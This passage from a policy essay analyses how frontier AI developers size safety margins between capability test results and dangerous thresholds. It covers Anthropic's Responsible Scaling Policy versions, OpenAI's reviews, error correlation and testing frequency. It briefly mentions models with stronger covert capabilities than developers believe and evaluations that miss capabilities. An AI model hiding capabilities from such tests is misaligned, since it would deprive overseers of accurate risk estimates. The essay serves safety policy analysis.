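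Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger and also required a comprehensive assessment after six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, whichever came first. Anthropic measured this progress in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect, and it described a combined metric as an area of ongoing research.

Triggers of this kind limit each source of gain but not their combined effect. If six months of new methods are equivalent to tripling effective compute, a model with 3.9 times the effective compute could make a combined gain of almost 12-fold in just under six months without setting off either trigger. This will happen more often if enhancement and growth rise together. A trigger based on their estimated product would catch such gains, but it requires the metric Anthropic lacked. Even without that metric, the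 company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment at any time.

Version 2.2 also included some headroom in case someone fine-tuned or stole a model in the months after testing, although Anthropic said these effects were very difficult to estimate. It required informal forecasts of how much elicitation and test results would improve before the next round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. This resembles a conditional allowance, except that the developer shortens the interval between tests instead of enlarging the margin.

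By then Anthropic had dropped the sixfold buffer. A review of the policy's first year, available on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), found that the company had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. Some tests also lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. Anthropic judged the resulting risks to be minimal but concluded that evaluation science was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

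Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no compute trigger or numerical buffer. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new scaffold for an old public model doesn't clearly require a separate analysis, so such an enhancement may have to wait for the next report. The evaluation rules in these three versions state no assumption about whether the errors depend on each other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and sudden changes with scale as separate items among its limitations.

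Version 3.4 does use expectations about growth in one threshold. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automated research is a plausible cause. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared in November that it had met this threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. A developer in this position should not base its allowance for growth on older models alone.

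Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before wider release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for that model's capabilities and access, which is different from adding up numerical allowances.

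OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide capability limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer using perplexity alone could see growth from better initial training but miss much of the enhancement that came from the same research.

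Many developers publish too little for outsiders to estimate even the elicitation shortfall. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies with the elicitation requirements in the EU's Code of Practice. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it listed methods such as scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it found no mention of any such methods.

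### How much caution is worth its cost

People who favour straight addition can point to the change of pace at Anthropic. If AI speeds up research, that acceleration could produce better scaffolds and successors while leaving evaluators further behind. Straight addition doesn't require an estimate of the correlation among the three errors, and an outsider can easily check the sum. It allows for all three errors being large at once, though rare jumps can still exceed it.

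Adding the allowances can count a single gain twice. Suppose a low token cap hides 10 tasks that a model can already do. The shortfall allowance includes these 10 tasks. If the developer estimates enhancement by comparing old scores under the cap with later scores without it, the enhancement allowance includes them again. The margin then contains 20 tasks for a gain that can happen only once. Root-sum-of-squares would reduce this error but not remove it, because the overlap is in the allowances themselves. Developers can avoid it by measuring both quantities from the same thorough test or by using a joint allowance.

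Critics also object that large margins delay harmless models. Whether such a delay is justified depends on how correlated the errors are, which nobody knows. Suppose that, after the developer has included the expected values, a model is still a factor of 50 below the dangerous level. Straight addition requires a factor of 94, so the model has to wait. If the errors are independent, the chance that it will reach the dangerous level is only about 0.8%, and more than 99 in 100 such delays would be unnecessary. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the chance is 7.8%, which exceeds the 5% the developer was willing to accept, so the delay is justified.

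Delays put companies at a competitive disadvantage. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Chief executive Dario Amodei called this substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. OpenAI likewise says that its stronger evidence requirements slow its releases. Neither delay came from adding margins together, but they show how much a few extra weeks matter to a developer. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. A regulator who applied the same margin to every company would reduce that disadvantage but would still delay harmless models.

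The dispute matters less if a small shortage of margin has mild consequences. An insurer that falls below its Solvency II requirement, for example, has two months to submit a recovery plan. Similarly, an AI developer could restrict a model that is less than 14.6-fold below the dangerous level, and test one that is 14.6-fold to 94-fold below more thoroughly and more often. A model 50-fold below would then need another test before anyone decided to hold it back.

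### Testing more often

More frequent tests leave less time for enhancement and growth between them, so it matters less how the errors are correlated. Suppose the standard deviations in the worked example apply to a 12-month interval, and that the enhancement and growth errors shrink in proportion to the interval while the shortfall error stays the same.

| Interval between tests | Reserve if errors are independent | Reserve if perfectly correlated | Ratio |
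|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14.6 | 94 | 6.5 |
| 6 months | 5.3 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 3 months | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 month | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

A developer who assumes the worst correlation needs a reserve 6.5 times as large as one who assumes independence if tests are annual, but only twice as large if they are quarterly. The benefit of more frequent testing comes more slowly if the errors consist of many small, unrelated surprises, because their standard deviations then shrink with the square root of the time between tests. In that case, the developer would have to test quarterly to reach the reserves in the six-month row. Even with constant testing, it would still need a reserve of about 3.1 for the elicitation shortfall.

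Shorter intervals also limit the error from an unnoticed change of pace. In an example from version 3.4, effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year when progress is twice as fast. A developer who expected normal growth in the faster year would underestimate effective compute by a factor of 9 after a year, 3 after six months and about 1.7 after three months. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so even a six-month interval can include several successors.

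Rushed tests can cancel part of this benefit. Anthropic moved from three-month to six-month intervals because the shorter ones forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and improving their methods. Suppose rushing quarterly tests raises the standard deviation of the shortfall error from 0.3 to 0.45. The reserve then ranges from 6.1 with independent errors to 13 with perfectly correlated ones, compared with 5.3 to 17 for careful tests every six months. Quarterly testing therefore requires a larger reserve than six-monthly testing if the errors are independent, but a smaller one if they are strongly correlated.

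Developers can avoid this choice by running quick checks between thorough tests. The EU Code already requires something similar. According to Samwald and colleagues, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, inference compute or new tools, and expand the assessment if the results warrant it. The quick checks would help with the margin only if developers ran them on old models with new scaffolds as well as on new models.

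Retesting helps only if the developer can act on the result. A developer can restrict access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. For those models, the margin at release has to cover all the enhancement that people may later achieve, not just what they may achieve before the next test.
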